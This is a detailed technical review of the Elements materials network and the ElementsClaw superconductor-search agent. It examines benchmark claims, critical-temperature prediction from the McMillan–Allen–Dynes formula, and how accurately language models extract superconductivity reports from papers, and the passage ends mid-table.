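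Better evidence for pretraining comes from the full-size Elements network. Li and colleagues used it to predict band gaps (the energy that electrons need to start carrying current, which is zero in a metal) for crystals in JARVIS, a US database of calculated properties. Without pretraining, the billion-parameter network had an average error of 0.21 eV, worse than several older and smaller models. Pretraining reduced the error to 0.09 eV, below the 0.127 eV of the best earlier model in the comparison.

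### Results on general benchmarks

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Elements on 22 benchmark tasks: two from QM9, four from Matbench, 14 from DPA-2 and two in structure generation, where it came first. They took competing models' results from earlier publications.

QM9 contains about 134,000 small organic molecules. The two tasks are to predict the energies of the highest orbital that holds electrons (HOMO) and the lowest empty one (LUMO). Elements had average errors of 10 and 8.9 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV), about a quarter lower than the 13.4 and 12.2 of GotenNet, the previous leader. EquiformerV2 itself had errors of 14.4 and 13.3.

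Matbench is a set of tests on crystals. Elements came first on two of the four tasks that the team chose:

| Task | Elements | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Metal or non-metal (score, higher is better) | 0.9628 ± 0.0010 | 0.9520 ± 0.0071 (CGCNN) |
| Band gap (error, eV) | 0.1514 ± 0.0030 | 0.1559 ± 0.0017 (coGN) |
| Formation energy of perovskites (error, eV per cell) | 0.0274 ± 0.0006 | 0.0269 (coGN and SchNet) |
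| Refractive index (error) | 0.2936 ± 0.0736 | 0.2711 ± 0.0714 (MODNet) |

The metal test is the most relevant to superconductivity, since non-metals rarely superconduct. Elements and its nearest competitor perform similarly on the other three tasks. For refractive index, the uncertainty is several times larger than the difference between their results.

The DPA-2 sets test predictions of energies and forces for structures out of equilibrium, from alloys and water to drug-like molecules. The errors here are root-mean-square values, which give large mistakes extra weight. Elements had the lowest force error on 13 of the 14 sets, often by a wide margin. On a set of catalyst surfaces with attached molecules, its error was 28.6 meV/Å, against 45.2 for the next-best model. GemNet-OC did better on Cluster-P, a set of atomic clusters, with an error of 69.6 against 78.6 for Elements. The main text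 omits this result and describes Elements as the most accurate on forces in every category.

On energies, Elements came first on nine sets, tied for first on one and lost on four:

| Set | Elements (meV per atom) | Best competitor (meV per atom) |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1.3 | 1.2 (DPA-2) |
| Tungsten | 4.4 | 4.0 (Allegro) |
| Water | 0.8 | 0.5 (DPA-2) |
| Ferroelectrics | 2.7 | 0.6 (DPA-2) |

The atomic model did worse than all six competitors on ferroelectrics, materials with a built-in electric polarization. Its error was more than four times that of the best model, which is too large a shortfall to call "marginal", as Li and colleagues do.

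The 29 April version of the paper claims state-of-the-art performance on all 22 tasks. If a DPA-2 set counts as a win only when Elements leads or ties on both energy and forces, Elements comes first on 15 of the 22, which is still a strong record for one pretrained network.

### Have other models overtaken it?

The most serious weakness of the Matbench comparison for Elements is that it omits both versions of JMP, another large pretrained network. *From Molecules to Materials* (2023) introduced JMP and reported that the larger version beat all previous results on every Matbench task tested, even though its pretraining covered small molecules and catalyst surfaces rather than bulk crystals. *MatterTune* (2025), a software platform for fine-tuning such models, reproduced the smaller version's published accuracy on most tasks. The competitors the comparison does include are mostly smaller networks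 without comparable pretraining, so first place does not establish that Elements leads the field, especially on band gap, where it beats coGN by only 3%.

Size does not distinguish Elements from other models either. According to *Are neural scaling laws leading quantum chemistry astray?* (2025), UMA-M-1.1 has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on more than 101 million molecular calculations. Li and colleagues do not compare Elements with UMA-M-1.1.

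At least one newer model is much less accurate than Elements on QM9. *Dual-Level Atomic and Coordination Geometry Learning for Crystal Property Prediction* (July 2026) reports errors of 30.6 meV for HOMO and 23.7 meV for LUMO, about three times those of Elements. But its model is a specialized graph network, so the comparison is weak evidence of how Elements would do against the large pretrained models.

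High scores may also overstate how well any of these models would do on new compounds because, as *MatterTune* points out, Matbench draws its training and test crystals from the same datasets. Elements has a further advantage because its pretraining data include structures from the Materials Project, which is also a source of Matbench's crystals. Li and colleagues do not describe removing the overlap. The pretraining data would not have included the answers for band gap or metallicity, but they may have included some of the test structures.

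### What the computing cost

According to the paper's abstract, ElementsClaw screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 GPU hours, or about 24 crystals per second per GPU. This figure covers only the final screening. Pretraining took about 18,300 GPU hours (64 Nvidia H100s for 286 hours), roughly 650 times as many. The gap in actual computation is even larger, because the team screened the crystals on H20s, much slower chips that Nvidia designed to comply with US export limits.

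Fine-tuning took additional compute. Fine-tuning Elements-E alone took eight passes through about 12 million structures, or 96 million examples, compared with 250 million in the two passes of pretraining. If each example took about as long as in pretraining, this one tool needed around 7,000 more H100 hours. These figures exclude the DFT calculations behind the training data, which other groups had already run.

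Elements still saves time when pretraining is counted. Averaged over the 2.4 million crystals, pretraining took about 27 seconds of GPU time per crystal, while the full DFT calculation for Zr₂VRe₃ took two days. The team can also reuse Elements for other searches without pretraining it again.

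## Predicting the critical temperature from calculated physics

Elements-T is the copy of Elements that predicts critical temperature, and ElementsClaw uses it for the first round of screening in its searches. Elements-T was trained on critical temperatures calculated for conventional superconductors rather than measured in a laboratory. Its predictions can therefore be wrong either because the network doesn't reproduce the calculation accurately or because the calculation itself doesn't match the real material.

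### The McMillan–Allen–Dynes formula

A calculation of Tc for a conventional superconductor usually ends with a formula that William McMillan published in 1968 and Philip Allen and Robert Dynes revised in 1975:

Tc = (ω_log / 1.2) × exp[ −1.04 (1 + λ) / (λ − μ* (1 + 0.62 λ)) ]

- **ω_log** is an average frequency of the lattice vibrations, written as a temperature. A value of 200 K corresponds to about four trillion vibrations per second. The average uses the logarithms of the frequencies and gives more weight to vibrations that couple strongly to electrons. If λ stays the same, doubling ω_log doubles Tc. Light atoms vibrate faster than heavy ones, which helps explain the high critical temperatures of hydrogen-rich compounds such as LaH₁₀.
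- **λ**, the electron–phonon coupling, appears on both sides of the fraction. In the denominator it represents the attraction that binds electron pairs. In the numerator it works against pairing, because an electron that drags a distortion of the lattice along with it behaves as if it were heavier by a factor of 1 + λ.
- **μ\*** is the repulsion between electrons. It is much weaker than the full electrical repulsion, because the paired electrons pass the same spot at different times. The customary values run from 0.10 to 0.15.
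- **1.2, 1.04 and 0.62** come from fitting the formula to numerical solutions of a more complete theory.

If the repulsion term is as large as λ, the compound does not superconduct. The formula never gives a Tc above about a quarter of ω_log, however large λ becomes. The more complete theory has no such limit, and Allen and Dynes supplied two correction factors for very strong coupling. The version Li and colleagues print omits these factors, so it tends to underestimate Tc for the most strongly coupled compounds.

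### How a small error in λ changes the answer

Take a compound with ω_log = 200 K, λ = 0.70 and μ* = 0.1:

1. The numerator is 1.04 × 1.70 = 1.768.
2. The denominator is 0.70 − 0.1 × 1.434 = 0.557.
3. Their ratio is 3.18, and exp(−3.18) = 0.042.
4. Multiplying by 200 / 1.2 gives a Tc of about 7.0 K.

Elements-T has an average error of 0.08 in λ. Because λ sits inside an exponential, the effect of that error depends on how strong the coupling is:

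| True λ | Tc (K) | Tc if λ is 0.08 too low (K) | Tc if λ is 0.08 too high (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.6 |
| 0.50 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| 1.00 | 13.9 | 12.2 | 15.6 |
| 1.50 | 22.8 | 21.6 | 23.9 |

In relative terms, the error matters most for weak superconductors. A compound with a λ of 0.50 should fail the agent's 4 K test, but it would pass if λ were overestimated by 0.08.

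The other two inputs also affect the predicted temperature. The average error in ω_log is about 24 K, which would change the 7.0 K result by about 0.8 K. Raising μ* from 0.10 to 0.13, also a common choice, lowers the result to 5.3 K. A test against calculated temperatures cannot detect a poor choice of μ*, because those temperatures were calculated with the same value.

### What Elements-T learned from

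The calculations on superconductors come from two collections. Li and colleagues took 1,227 compounds from the first, the JARVIS database. The second is a large screening of conventional superconductors by Cerqueira, Sanna and Marques, with 8,241 structures.

The paper is inconsistent about what each collection contributed. According to the methods section, the Tc labels came from the 1,227 JARVIS compounds, and the larger collection supplied λ and ω_log. The supplement lists both as sources of critical temperatures. This affects how reliable the accuracy figures are, because Li and colleagues randomly held back a fifth of the data for validation. That would be about 245 compounds with a known Tc under the first description and almost 1,900 under the second.

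They also trained Elements-T on JARVIS properties that are not directly related to electron pairing: the band gap, the Seebeck coefficient (the voltage that a temperature difference produces), the electrical conductivity and the electrons' contribution to thermal conductivity. The last three each have two values, one for negative charge carriers and one for positive ones. With Tc, λ and ω_log, the model has ten outputs.

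This joint training is meant to help because the properties share causes. Learning to tell a good metal from an insulator can also help a network identify crystals that might superconduct, and JARVIS has far more examples of band gaps than of critical temperatures.

Most crystals have only some of the ten labels. The program fills in each missing label with a zero but ignores these placeholders when adding up the errors, a technique called masking. For example, a semiconductor with a known band gap but no Tc label affects the network's training only through its known properties. Without masking, the network would be trained to predict a Tc of zero for every crystal whose Tc label is missing.

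The errors do not count equally:

loss = 20 × L(Tc) + 5 × L(λ) + 5 × L(band gap) + L(ω_log) + L(six transport values)

Elements-T learns Tc, λ and ω_log as separate outputs, and this loss does not include the formula that relates them. The model can therefore give two different critical temperatures for one crystal, one predicted directly and one calculated from the predicted λ and ω_log.

Elements-T computes its direct output by assigning a value to each atom and averaging the values. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of averaging in SODNet, the network they built alongside the SuperCon3D dataset. The per-atom values show which atoms raise the prediction. *Supplementary Materials for Learning Superconductivity from Ordered and Disordered Material Structures* (2024) reports that in MgB₂ the boron atoms contributed more than the magnesium atoms. This agrees with the accepted explanation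 that vibrations of the boron layers cause most of the electron pairing. The per-atom values are only intermediate steps in the calculation, though, because a single atom has no critical temperature.

### Accuracy against calculated values

Li and colleagues compared the finished Elements-T with two versions that skipped pretraining, one of the same size and one with 28 million parameters:

| Average error | 28 million, no pretraining | 1 billion, no pretraining | 1 billion, pretrained |
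|---|---|---|---|
| Tc, direct output (K) | 1.60 | 1.26 | 0.98 |
| Tc, through the formula (K) | 1.62 | 1.39 | 1.16 |
| λ | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| ω_log (K) | 29.82 | 26.17 | 23.76 |
| Seebeck coefficient, positive carriers (μV/K) | 60.82 | 48.83 | 32.80 |

(The main text gives the best Tc error as 0.992 K.)

Increasing the network's size and pretraining it each cut the error in Tc by a little over a fifth. Pretraining reduced the error in λ more than the error in ω_log, which fell by only 9%. The small improvement in ω_log is surprising, because pretraining taught the network about forces, and a crystal's vibration frequencies depend on how those forces change as atoms move. There is no result for a small pretrained network, so the comparison does not show whether a pretrained network needs a billion parameters.

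The direct output is more accurate than the formula in all three versions. The λ errors in the table above suggest that this is because the formula magnifies mistakes in λ, while the direct output can learn to avoid the largest misses. However, a direct prediction gives less insight. If λ and ω_log imply 5 K and the direct output is 9 K, a physicist has reason to distrust the result, so reporting both would be an easy check.

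Li and colleagues also report an R² of 0.816 for calculated Tc. R² compares a model's squared errors with those from always predicting the average, which scores 0, while a perfect model scores 1. At 0.816, the root-mean-square error is about 43% of the standard deviation of the temperatures. The network clearly separates high values from low ones, but it does not yet reproduce the calculation closely.

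The network performed best on cubic crystals and slightly worse on the less symmetric triclinic, monoclinic and orthorhombic ones. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the network exploits symmetry. The difference could also mean that the network had seen more cubic examples, and Li and colleagues do not report a test that separates these explanations.

Errors will probably be larger in an actual search, partly because the training and validation sets come from a random split. Large screenings often place many combinations of elements in the same type of structure, so a compound in the validation set may have close relatives in the training set. The critical temperature is harder to predict for a crystal from an unfamiliar family.

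The search also depends mainly on unusually high predictions, for which the model has few examples to learn from. *Towards Experimentally Realizable Superconductors with Disorder-Aware Guided Diffusion* (2026), which describes a different superconductor generator, illustrates this shortage. Of the 7,183 structures in its fine-tuning data, only 290 (4%) are probably ordered and have critical temperatures above 5 K, and only 21 of those also count as fully stable. Picking the highest predictions from millions of crystals adds to the problem because it favors compounds whose critical temperatures the model has overestimated.

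All these figures measure agreement with other calculations, so the 0.98 K error does not show how close Elements-T comes to laboratory measurements.

### Accuracy against measured temperatures

To test Elements on real measurements, Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on the roughly one thousand ordered crystals in SuperCon3D. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn. The average error was 0.732 in logarithmic units. When they trained the network on calculated critical temperatures at the same time, the error fell to 0.703 and R² rose from 0.505 to 0.548.

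The paper labels the unit "logK", which could mean natural or base-ten logarithms. An error of 0.703 is a factor of about 2 with natural logarithms and about 5 with base ten.

The reported R² makes it possible to work out which is more likely:

1. An R² of 0.548 means that the root-mean-square error is √(1 − 0.548), or 67%, of the standard deviation of the logarithms.
2. A root-mean-square error is never smaller than the mean absolute error, here 0.703. The standard deviation must therefore be at least about 1.05.
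3. In base ten, that would be a factor of 11. If Tc were typically around 10 K and the logarithms followed a bell curve, about a third of the compounds would have to superconduct below 0.9 K or above 110 K.
4. With natural logarithms, the minimum is a factor of 2.9, which would put about two-thirds of the compounds between 3.5 and 29 K.

Very few known superconductors have critical temperatures above 110 K, so the logarithms are almost certainly natural. The typical error is then a factor of e^0.703, or about 2. For a compound with a critical temperature of 10 K, a typical prediction would be about 5 K or 20 K.

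Adding the calculated temperatures lowered the error by 0.029, but this gain could be chance because the results varied more than that between the ten parts of the data, by 0.109 without the calculated temperatures and 0.075 with them. An improvement would make sense, since most superconductors outside the unconventional families should follow the formula at least roughly.

Li and colleagues write that Elements surpassed all the competing models in this test. Their comparison omits the strongest results that Chen and colleagues had already published on the same dataset:

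| Model, ordered crystals only | Error (natural log) | Typical factor | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, structure | 0.578 ± 0.114 | 1.8 | 0.827 |
| SODNet | 0.622 ± 0.112 | 1.9 | 0.595 |
| Support vector machine, formula only | 0.632 ± 0.094 | 1.9 | 0.801 |
| Elements, with calculated Tc | 0.703 ± 0.075 | 2.0 | 0.548 |
| Elements | 0.732 ± 0.109 | 2.1 | 0.505 |
| ALIGNN | 0.755 ± 0.049 | 2.1 | 0.479 |
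| SchNet | 0.891 ± 0.041 | 2.4 | 0.401 |

A support vector machine is a standard method from the 1990s that works from features chosen by people. One of the two in the table uses only the chemical formula, yet it has a lower error than Elements, the billion-parameter network. The table rules out any claim that Elements leads on this dataset, but it does not prove that Elements is worse, because the differences in error are small compared with the variation between test sets.

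The comparison is reasonably fair. Five of the competing results that Li and colleagues list match those of Chen and colleagues to the last digit, which suggests that both papers used the same test conditions. The two papers also share two authors, Rui Jiao and Wenbing Huang.

A network pretrained on much less data came close to the same accuracy. *Siamese Foundation Models for Crystal Structure Prediction* describes this network, which was pretrained on about 940,000 crystals, less than 1% of the 125 million structures used for Elements. Its error was 0.761 with the known structures alone and 0.714 after a companion model generated structures for 748 superconductors that lacked them. That test divided the data into five parts instead of ten, so the comparison with Elements is only approximate.

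In the 29 April version of the paper, Li and colleagues make the broader claim that Elements "sets a new benchmark" in predicting critical temperature, "significantly surpassing existing baselines". This claim has a similar problem, because the published comparison for calculated Tc contains only other versions of Elements.

The SuperCon3D test also used a different network from Elements-T, the agent's tool. That network was trained on measured temperatures and Elements-T was not, so the factor of 2 describes what Elements can do with experimental data and may overstate the accuracy of the tool used in the search. Li and colleagues tested Elements-T itself against published reports, where it was more useful for ranking compounds than for predicting exact temperatures.

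### What the calculations leave out

The method fails for unconventional superconductors, such as cuprates and iron-based compounds, for two reasons. Standard DFT describes their electrons poorly, and Li and colleagues suggest adding data from more advanced methods, which require much more computation. The formula also assumes that lattice vibrations bind the electron pairs, so if something else binds them in a cuprate, even an exact λ would not give its Tc.

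Many of the best-known cuprates depend on doping, which produces a random mixture of atoms that Elements cannot represent. SODNet can represent this disorder, and its error on ordered crystals fell from 0.622 to 0.584 when Chen and colleagues added disordered crystals to its training data. Real samples also have missing atoms and depart slightly from the exact formula, and an idealized crystal leaves out both.

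The formula has no term for the effect of magnetism on electron pairs. The two electrons in a conventional pair have opposite spins, and a magnetic atom acts on those spins in opposite directions, which tends to break the pair. Li and colleagues attribute the failure of Zr₂VRe₃ in the laboratory to this effect.

The problem could extend well beyond vanadium. Of the 53 candidates on the agent's early shortlist, 14 contain praseodymium, neodymium, terbium, dysprosium, holmium or thulium, rare-earth elements whose atoms usually have strong magnetic moments. One of them, TbRe₂, has the fifth-highest predicted Tc on the list, at 8.56 K. Some compounds of these elements do superconduct, so the 14 won't necessarily fail. But a predictor trained without magnetic effects has no basis for lowering their predicted Tc. With a simple warning for magnetic elements, the chemists would have known which predictions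 to treat with caution.

Many hydrogen-rich superconductors exist only under very high pressure. Elements-T doesn't take pressure as an input, so pressure can affect its predictions only through the shorter distances between atoms. Li and colleagues also assume ordinary pressure when judging whether a compound can be made, and they state that this excludes high-pressure hydrides from the search.

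SODNet's predictions can be uneven at high pressure. For the hydride CaH₆ at 1.7 million atmospheres, it predicted 242 K against a measured 215 K, an error of 13%. For titanium at about 2.4 million atmospheres, it predicted 8.5 K against a measured 26 K. Chen and colleagues attribute the titanium error to the scarcity of such tightly packed structures in the training data.

### Can experimental labels supply what the theory lacks?

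Li and colleagues respond to these limits by pointing to Elements-C, the agent's classifier, which is trained on published laboratory results. An experimental label is correct whatever the mechanism, so it already accounts for magnetic fluctuations that cause superconductivity or magnetic atoms that prevent it. In their view, the classifier can therefore learn regularities that "idealized physics equations" miss.

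The argument is sound in principle, but it works best where there are many labelled examples of similar compounds and less well for rare mechanisms. Li and colleagues describe learning from "vast, high-dimensional datasets of real-world experimental outcomes", but Elements-C learned from 543 labelled materials. A few examples of an unusual family may be enough to recognize a close relative, but probably not to explain why the family superconducts or to identify a new family that superconducts for the same reason.

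SODNet, by comparison, was trained directly on measured temperatures, including those of cuprates and iron-based superconductors. When Chen and colleagues ran it on the ICSD, the candidates they considered most credible were all variants of known superconductors. One was a strontium copper oxide missing part of its strontium, whose parent compound superconducts at 91 K. SODNet's predictions were much stranger for materials less like its training data. It predicted 161 K for an alloy of barium and calcium, two metals known to superconduct only under high pressure and at far lower temperatures.

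ElementsClaw's method of collecting labels creates a more basic problem. The agent searched the literature only for crystals whose critical temperature Elements-T had predicted to be above 4 K. If this physics-based model predicted a lower value for an unconventional superconductor, that compound could not become a training example. The classifier can therefore learn from the labels about compounds that the calculations overrate, but almost nothing about those they wrongly reject.

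The search can still select a few unconventional superconductors. One confirmed compound, Rb₂Cr₃As₃, is a chromium arsenide that its discoverers described as unconventional. Elements-T predicted a critical temperature of 6.8 K for it, and the measured value is 4.8 K. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the model was trained on calculations that assume a different mechanism.

The agent's use of the finished classifier is one-sided in the same way. A crystal must have a predicted Tc above 4 K and also pass Elements-C, so a positive classification cannot restore a compound that Elements-T has rejected. The classifier also failed to exclude Zr₂VRe₃, the known failure in the other direction, giving it a confidence of 0.986.

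Li and colleagues could make the experimental labels more useful without waiting for a better theory. They could run the literature search on a sample of crystals with low predicted Tc to supply the missing examples. They could also let a very high classifier score override a low predicted Tc. Cuprates would remain difficult until the model can also represent disordered crystals.

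## Reading published papers for reports of superconductivity

Elements-T was trained on calculations, so the first stage of ElementsClaw's search checks its predictions against published experiments. Language models read papers about the crystals that Elements-T ranked highly and record whether anyone has found them to superconduct. These records later served as training data for the classifier Elements-C.

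### From 72,000 crystals to 543 answers

The starting structures came from MPDS and from a database of kagome crystals, in which some of the atoms form a flat pattern of triangles joined at their corners.

| Group | Crystals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Structures from both databases | about 72,000 | – |
| Predicted Tc above 4 K | 1,524 | 2.1% of the pool |
| – reported as superconductors | 158 | 10.4% of the 1,524 |
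| – labelled as non-superconductors | 385 | 25.3% of the 1,524 |
| – unsettled | 981 | 64.4% of the 1,524 |

It isn't surprising that the unsettled group is the largest, since nobody has tested many of the known crystals for superconductivity.

Reading papers on only 2% of the pool kept the work manageable, but the screen cannot show how many known superconductors Elements-T wrongly rejected among the other 70,000 crystals.

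### What the model reads and what it returns

For each candidate, the agent retrieves research articles and passes them to GPT-5.4 one at a time. With each article comes a short text file that lists the edges of the unit cell and the position of every atom. The first prompt asks three questions about the article:

1. Does it report an experiment showing that this material superconducts, and at what temperature?
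2. Does the crystal in the article have the same structure as the one in the file?
3. How did the researchers make it?

A second prompt asks the model to combine its answers from all the articles into one verdict.

The file counts the atoms in a whole cell, so a file listing six niobium and two tin atoms matches the formula Nb₃Sn used in papers. Matching the structure is harder. Li and colleagues tell the model not to answer "yes" if the crystal system or structure type differs, or if the cell dimensions differ by more than 5%. Crystals with the same symmetry can still have different atomic arrangements, as manganese phosphide (MnP) and iron boride (FeB) do. If the published superconductor is a different polymorph, the correct answer is that superconductivity has "not been proved" for this crystal.

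This strictness is justified because the confirmed superconductors include three structures of molybdenum nitride (MoN), with measured critical temperatures of 5, 12.1 and 13.8 K.

The final verdict has seven fields:

| Field | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Superconducting | Yes, no, no by "common sense", or not proved |
| Tc | A number or a range, in kelvins |
| Easy to synthesize | Yes, no, or not provided |
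| Toxic | Yes if it contains beryllium, mercury or thallium |
| Experimental structure | Yes if the structure comes from MPDS |
| Formula matches | Yes or no |
| Structure note | A description of up to 50 words |

The synthesis field records whether an ordinary laboratory could make the compound. The answer is "no" if it needs more than 5 gigapascals of pressure, about 50,000 atmospheres. The temperature limit depends on the method: 3,000 °C for brief melting in an electric arc, 1,600 °C for long heating in open air, 1,200 °C in a sealed quartz tube, 1,150 °C in flowing oxygen and 210 °C for reactions in solution.

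The short toxicity list doesn't flag compounds of arsenic, cadmium or lead. Its mercury rule does flag the cuprates with the highest critical temperatures known at ordinary pressure. Neither field affects the decision about superconductivity. The agent uses both later to choose compounds that chemists can make safely.

### Temperatures that belong to something else

A paper about one superconductor may mention a dozen temperatures, most of which are not its Tc. Li and colleagues warn the model about several common confusions, and other studies of automated reading show that these mistakes happen.

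Papers often mention the Tc of another material for comparison, such as MgB₂ (39 K) or YBCO (92 K), and a language model can assign that value to the wrong compound. *Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model* (Lu, 2026) describes a database drawn from 26,210 papers. At one point it listed YBCO at 39 K, because a paragraph had given the values for both compounds. *A Domain-Aware Pipeline for Structured Extraction and Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (Iorsh, Kapitonov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar error, in which a small language model gave the Tc of niobium diboride (NbB₂) as 39.0 K instead of 9.5 K. The search had found the right paper but passed the wrong passage to the model.

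A temperature extracted from a paper may belong to a different kind of transition, since materials also become magnetic or change structure at particular temperatures. *LeMat-Synth* (2025), which describes a toolbox that reads figures as well as text, checked every extracted Tc of 150 K or more. These values came from seven papers, and only the one for hydrogen sulfide (H₃S) was correct. For the other six, the model had read the wrong axis of a graph or mistaken an unrelated feature in the electrical resistance for superconductivity.

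ElementsClaw classes a theoretical prediction without an experiment as "not proved". Lu had 500 database records checked and found that 38 (7.6%) held calculated temperatures. The database had marked 23 of these as calculated and wrongly stored the other 15 as measured.

A paper that mentions superconductivity does not necessarily report it, since the word may appear only in the introduction. Many laboratories also measure ordinary magnetism with a SQUID, an instrument that contains a superconducting circuit, so a mention of one is not evidence that the sample superconducts.

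If no paper reports a test of the material for superconductivity, the model must answer "not proved". It may answer "no" only if someone tested for it and did not find it.

The seven fields leave out the lowest temperature the experimenters reached, which limits what even a real negative result can show. A laboratory that stops at 4.2 K cannot rule out superconductivity at 2.5 K, where Hf₂₁Re₂₅ later turned out to superconduct. Software can easily mishandle such a limit. In an example from Lu, a paper stated that some iron selenide films were not superconducting down to 6.5 K, and the database recorded 6.5 K as their Tc. If ElementsClaw also recorded the lowest temperature tested, its users could separate firm negatives from weak ones.

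### Insulators ruled out by "common sense"

Li and colleagues make one exception to the rule about untested materials. The model may label a crystal a non-superconductor without any test if its chemistry marks it as an ordinary insulator. The decision depends on oxidation states, the charges that chemists assign to atoms in a compound. If every atom has its usual charge and the charges cancel, there are normally no electrons free to carry a current. The model looks for four kinds of compound:

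- oxides of a single element in its most stable oxidation state, such as SiO₂ and Al₂O₃
- fluorides with the usual charges throughout, such as Na₃AlF₆
- salts of familiar acids, such as carbonates, sulfates and phosphates
- compounds of three or more elements with the usual charges throughout, such as MgAl₂O₄

The model may not apply the shortcut to families that contain many superconductors: metals and alloys; metal nitrides, carbides and borides; layered compounds such as FeSe; copper oxides; and heavy-fermion compounds.

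The rules are sensible for ideal crystals but can fail for real ones. Strontium titanate (SrTiO₃) fits the fourth rule and is an insulator when pure, yet it superconducts below about half a kelvin when a little of its oxygen is missing.

A bigger concern is that Li and colleagues call all 385 negatives "verified non-superconductors", although a label based on these rules is inferred from a formula rather than tested by experiment. They do not report how many of the 385 came from the rules. The number may be small, because Elements-T had already predicted a Tc above 4 K for every candidate and should have rejected most insulators. The number still matters for judging Elements-C, because telling an insulator from a superconductor is much easier than telling an ordinary metal from a superconducting one.

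### How many reports did the models miss?

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read the papers three times. The runs found 143, 144 and 145 of the 158 superconductors, and 154 combined. Opus 4.6 then reviewed the unsettled cases, and people checked every positive.

These results are recall figures, although Li and colleagues call them "accuracies". Recall was about 91% for a single run and 97.5% (154 out of 158) for the three runs combined.

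Repeating the run helped, but less than it would have if the mistakes had been random:

1. The three runs missed 15, 14 and 13 of the 158, or 9.5%, 8.9% and 8.2%.
2. If the misses were independent, the chance that all three runs would miss the same compound would be 0.095 × 0.089 × 0.082, or about 0.0007.
3. Among 158 compounds, that comes to about 0.1 expected misses. The actual number was four.

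Some compounds are therefore consistently hard for GPT-5.4, and it probably would not have found them with more runs. A review by a different model or a person is more useful.

The four misses were tungsten boride (BW), Zr₂Ir, CaSi₂ and V₃Pb. The first three have the same cause. Crystallographers can describe a crystal with a primitive cell, the smallest box that repeats, or with a larger conventional cell that shows the symmetry more clearly. The files contained primitive cells and the papers described conventional ones, which have twice the volume for BW and CaSi₂. GPT-5.4 therefore did not recognize that the structures were the same, although the first prompt included an instruction to watch for such differences.

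This problem should be easy to fix. Pymatgen, which the agent already uses for other tasks, can convert a structure to its conventional cell before the language model receives it. In the fourth miss, GPT-5.4 simply failed to extract V₃Pb from a table in the source textbook.

A more basic weakness of the 97.5% recall is that the pipeline itself produced the list of 158. If GPT-5.4 missed a superconductor in all three runs and Opus 4.6 also missed it, or if the agent never retrieved the right paper, the compound is not on the list and does not count as an error. The number of superconductors among the 1,524 candidates is unknown, so the true recall is too.

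The agent later removed 41 known cases from the supposedly unsettled crystals, which suggests that the literature search missed more reports. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that language models can invent facts and may miss preprints and papers in languages other than English.

An independent list would give a better test. SuperCon3D has about a thousand ordered superconductors, and only 92 of them are among the agent's 158. Many of the rest may have a Tc below 4 K or be missing from the starting pool. But the team could test the agent on the SuperCon3D crystals that are in the pool by removing the known answers and counting how many it finds. This would also show whether each miss came from Elements-T or the language model.

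False positives are less worrying because people checked every positive. But Li and colleagues do not report how many the checkers rejected, so GPT-5.4's precision on its own is unknown. Anyone who wanted to skip the manual check would need that figure.

### How well other automated readers do

Lu's audit measures the precision of the extracted records, which the ElementsClaw figures leave out. Two language models that were not used to build the database each checked 500 records against the full papers. The first marked 93.4% of the values as present in the paper and assigned to the right material, and the second marked 91.8%.

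Those records had already passed strict automatic checks. For example, the database accepted a number only if the exact supporting words appeared in the paper. The unfiltered output was much worse. Of 19,576 proposed records, 8,076 were for materials that are not superconductors. Lu stores the supporting sentence with each value so anyone can check it. ElementsClaw's seven fields include no quotation, and adding one would make its negative labels much easier to check.

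Iorsh and colleagues report far lower accuracy. On 33 materials that experts had checked by hand, their software identified the right material in 81.8% of cases but paired it with the right Tc in only 45.5%. They counted a Tc as correct if it was within 8 K of the true value, which is a very wide margin for compounds that superconduct at 5 K. Their extractor uses rules about the surrounding text instead of a large language model, so its failures show that the task is hard but can't be used to predict how well GPT-5.4 would do.

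Some projects have not measured their error rates. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026), a report on a materials-science hackathon, describes a pipeline that turns superconductivity papers into database entries. People judged the pipeline's first entries correct, but the team left measuring precision and recall for future work.

None of these tests checks whether the paper and the database describe the same polymorph, which is the hardest part of ElementsClaw's task. The manual check of the 158 positives is therefore the best reason to trust them, and the negatives have weaker support.

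### The 66 superconductors missing from SuperCon3D

Of the 158 confirmed superconductors, 66 are not in SuperCon3D. Li and colleagues present them as evidence that the agent can recover scattered knowledge and link it to crystal structures. The 66 entries cover 62 formulas because MoN appears three times and ZrRuP and ZrRh twice each. Fourteen have a measured Tc above 10 K.

"Rediscovery" can be misleading here, because many of these compounds were never lost. Niobium nitride (NbN) is a standard material for superconducting detectors, and engineers have made superconducting wire from Nb₃Al and V₃Ga for decades. SuperCon3D lacks them because of its strict structural matching. Li and colleagues describe the 66 in their discussion as absent from "the standard SuperCon database", but they compared the compounds with the much smaller SuperCon3D.

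Correct answers about the famous compounds are also weak evidence that the agent reads well. GPT-5.4's training data almost certainly describes NbN as a superconductor, so the model could give the right answer without understanding the paper. Obscure compounds such as Nb₂CS and La₃InB make a better test.

At least five of the 66 are high-pressure phases. The hydrides PrH₉, NdH₉ and BaH₁₂ exist only at around a million atmospheres. Aluminium antimonide (AlSb) and indium antimonide (InSb) are semiconductors under ordinary conditions, and the listed structures are metallic forms that appear under pressure. These are real superconductors, but chemists could not make them within the agent's synthesis limits.

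The list is still useful because it links 66 superconducting structures to published measurements. Anyone building a larger version of SuperCon3D could add these structures after checking them. The list also shows that Elements-T predicts a Tc above 4 K for many real superconductors of quite different types, from simple nitrides to layered carbon compounds.

### Comparing Elements-T with measurements

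Li and colleagues used the 543 labelled crystals to test Elements-T against experiment. They grouped the crystals by predicted Tc and calculated the precision for each group. Precision rose from 15.9% in the lowest group to 72.4% for predictions above 15 K, and was 29% across all 543 crystals.

High predictions are therefore useful for choosing which crystals to examine first. The 72.4% is only approximate, because few crystals have such high predictions. The smallest group that could give this percentage is 29 crystals, 21 of them superconductors, and for a group that size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 85%.

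Precision may also be lower for new compounds. Researchers often don't report negative results, so superconductors may be more common among the labelled crystals than among the 981 unsettled ones. Some of the 543 may also have been in Elements-T's training data, with calculated critical temperatures.

The individual temperatures are much less reliable than the ranking:

| Compound | Predicted Tc (K) | Measured Tc (K) |
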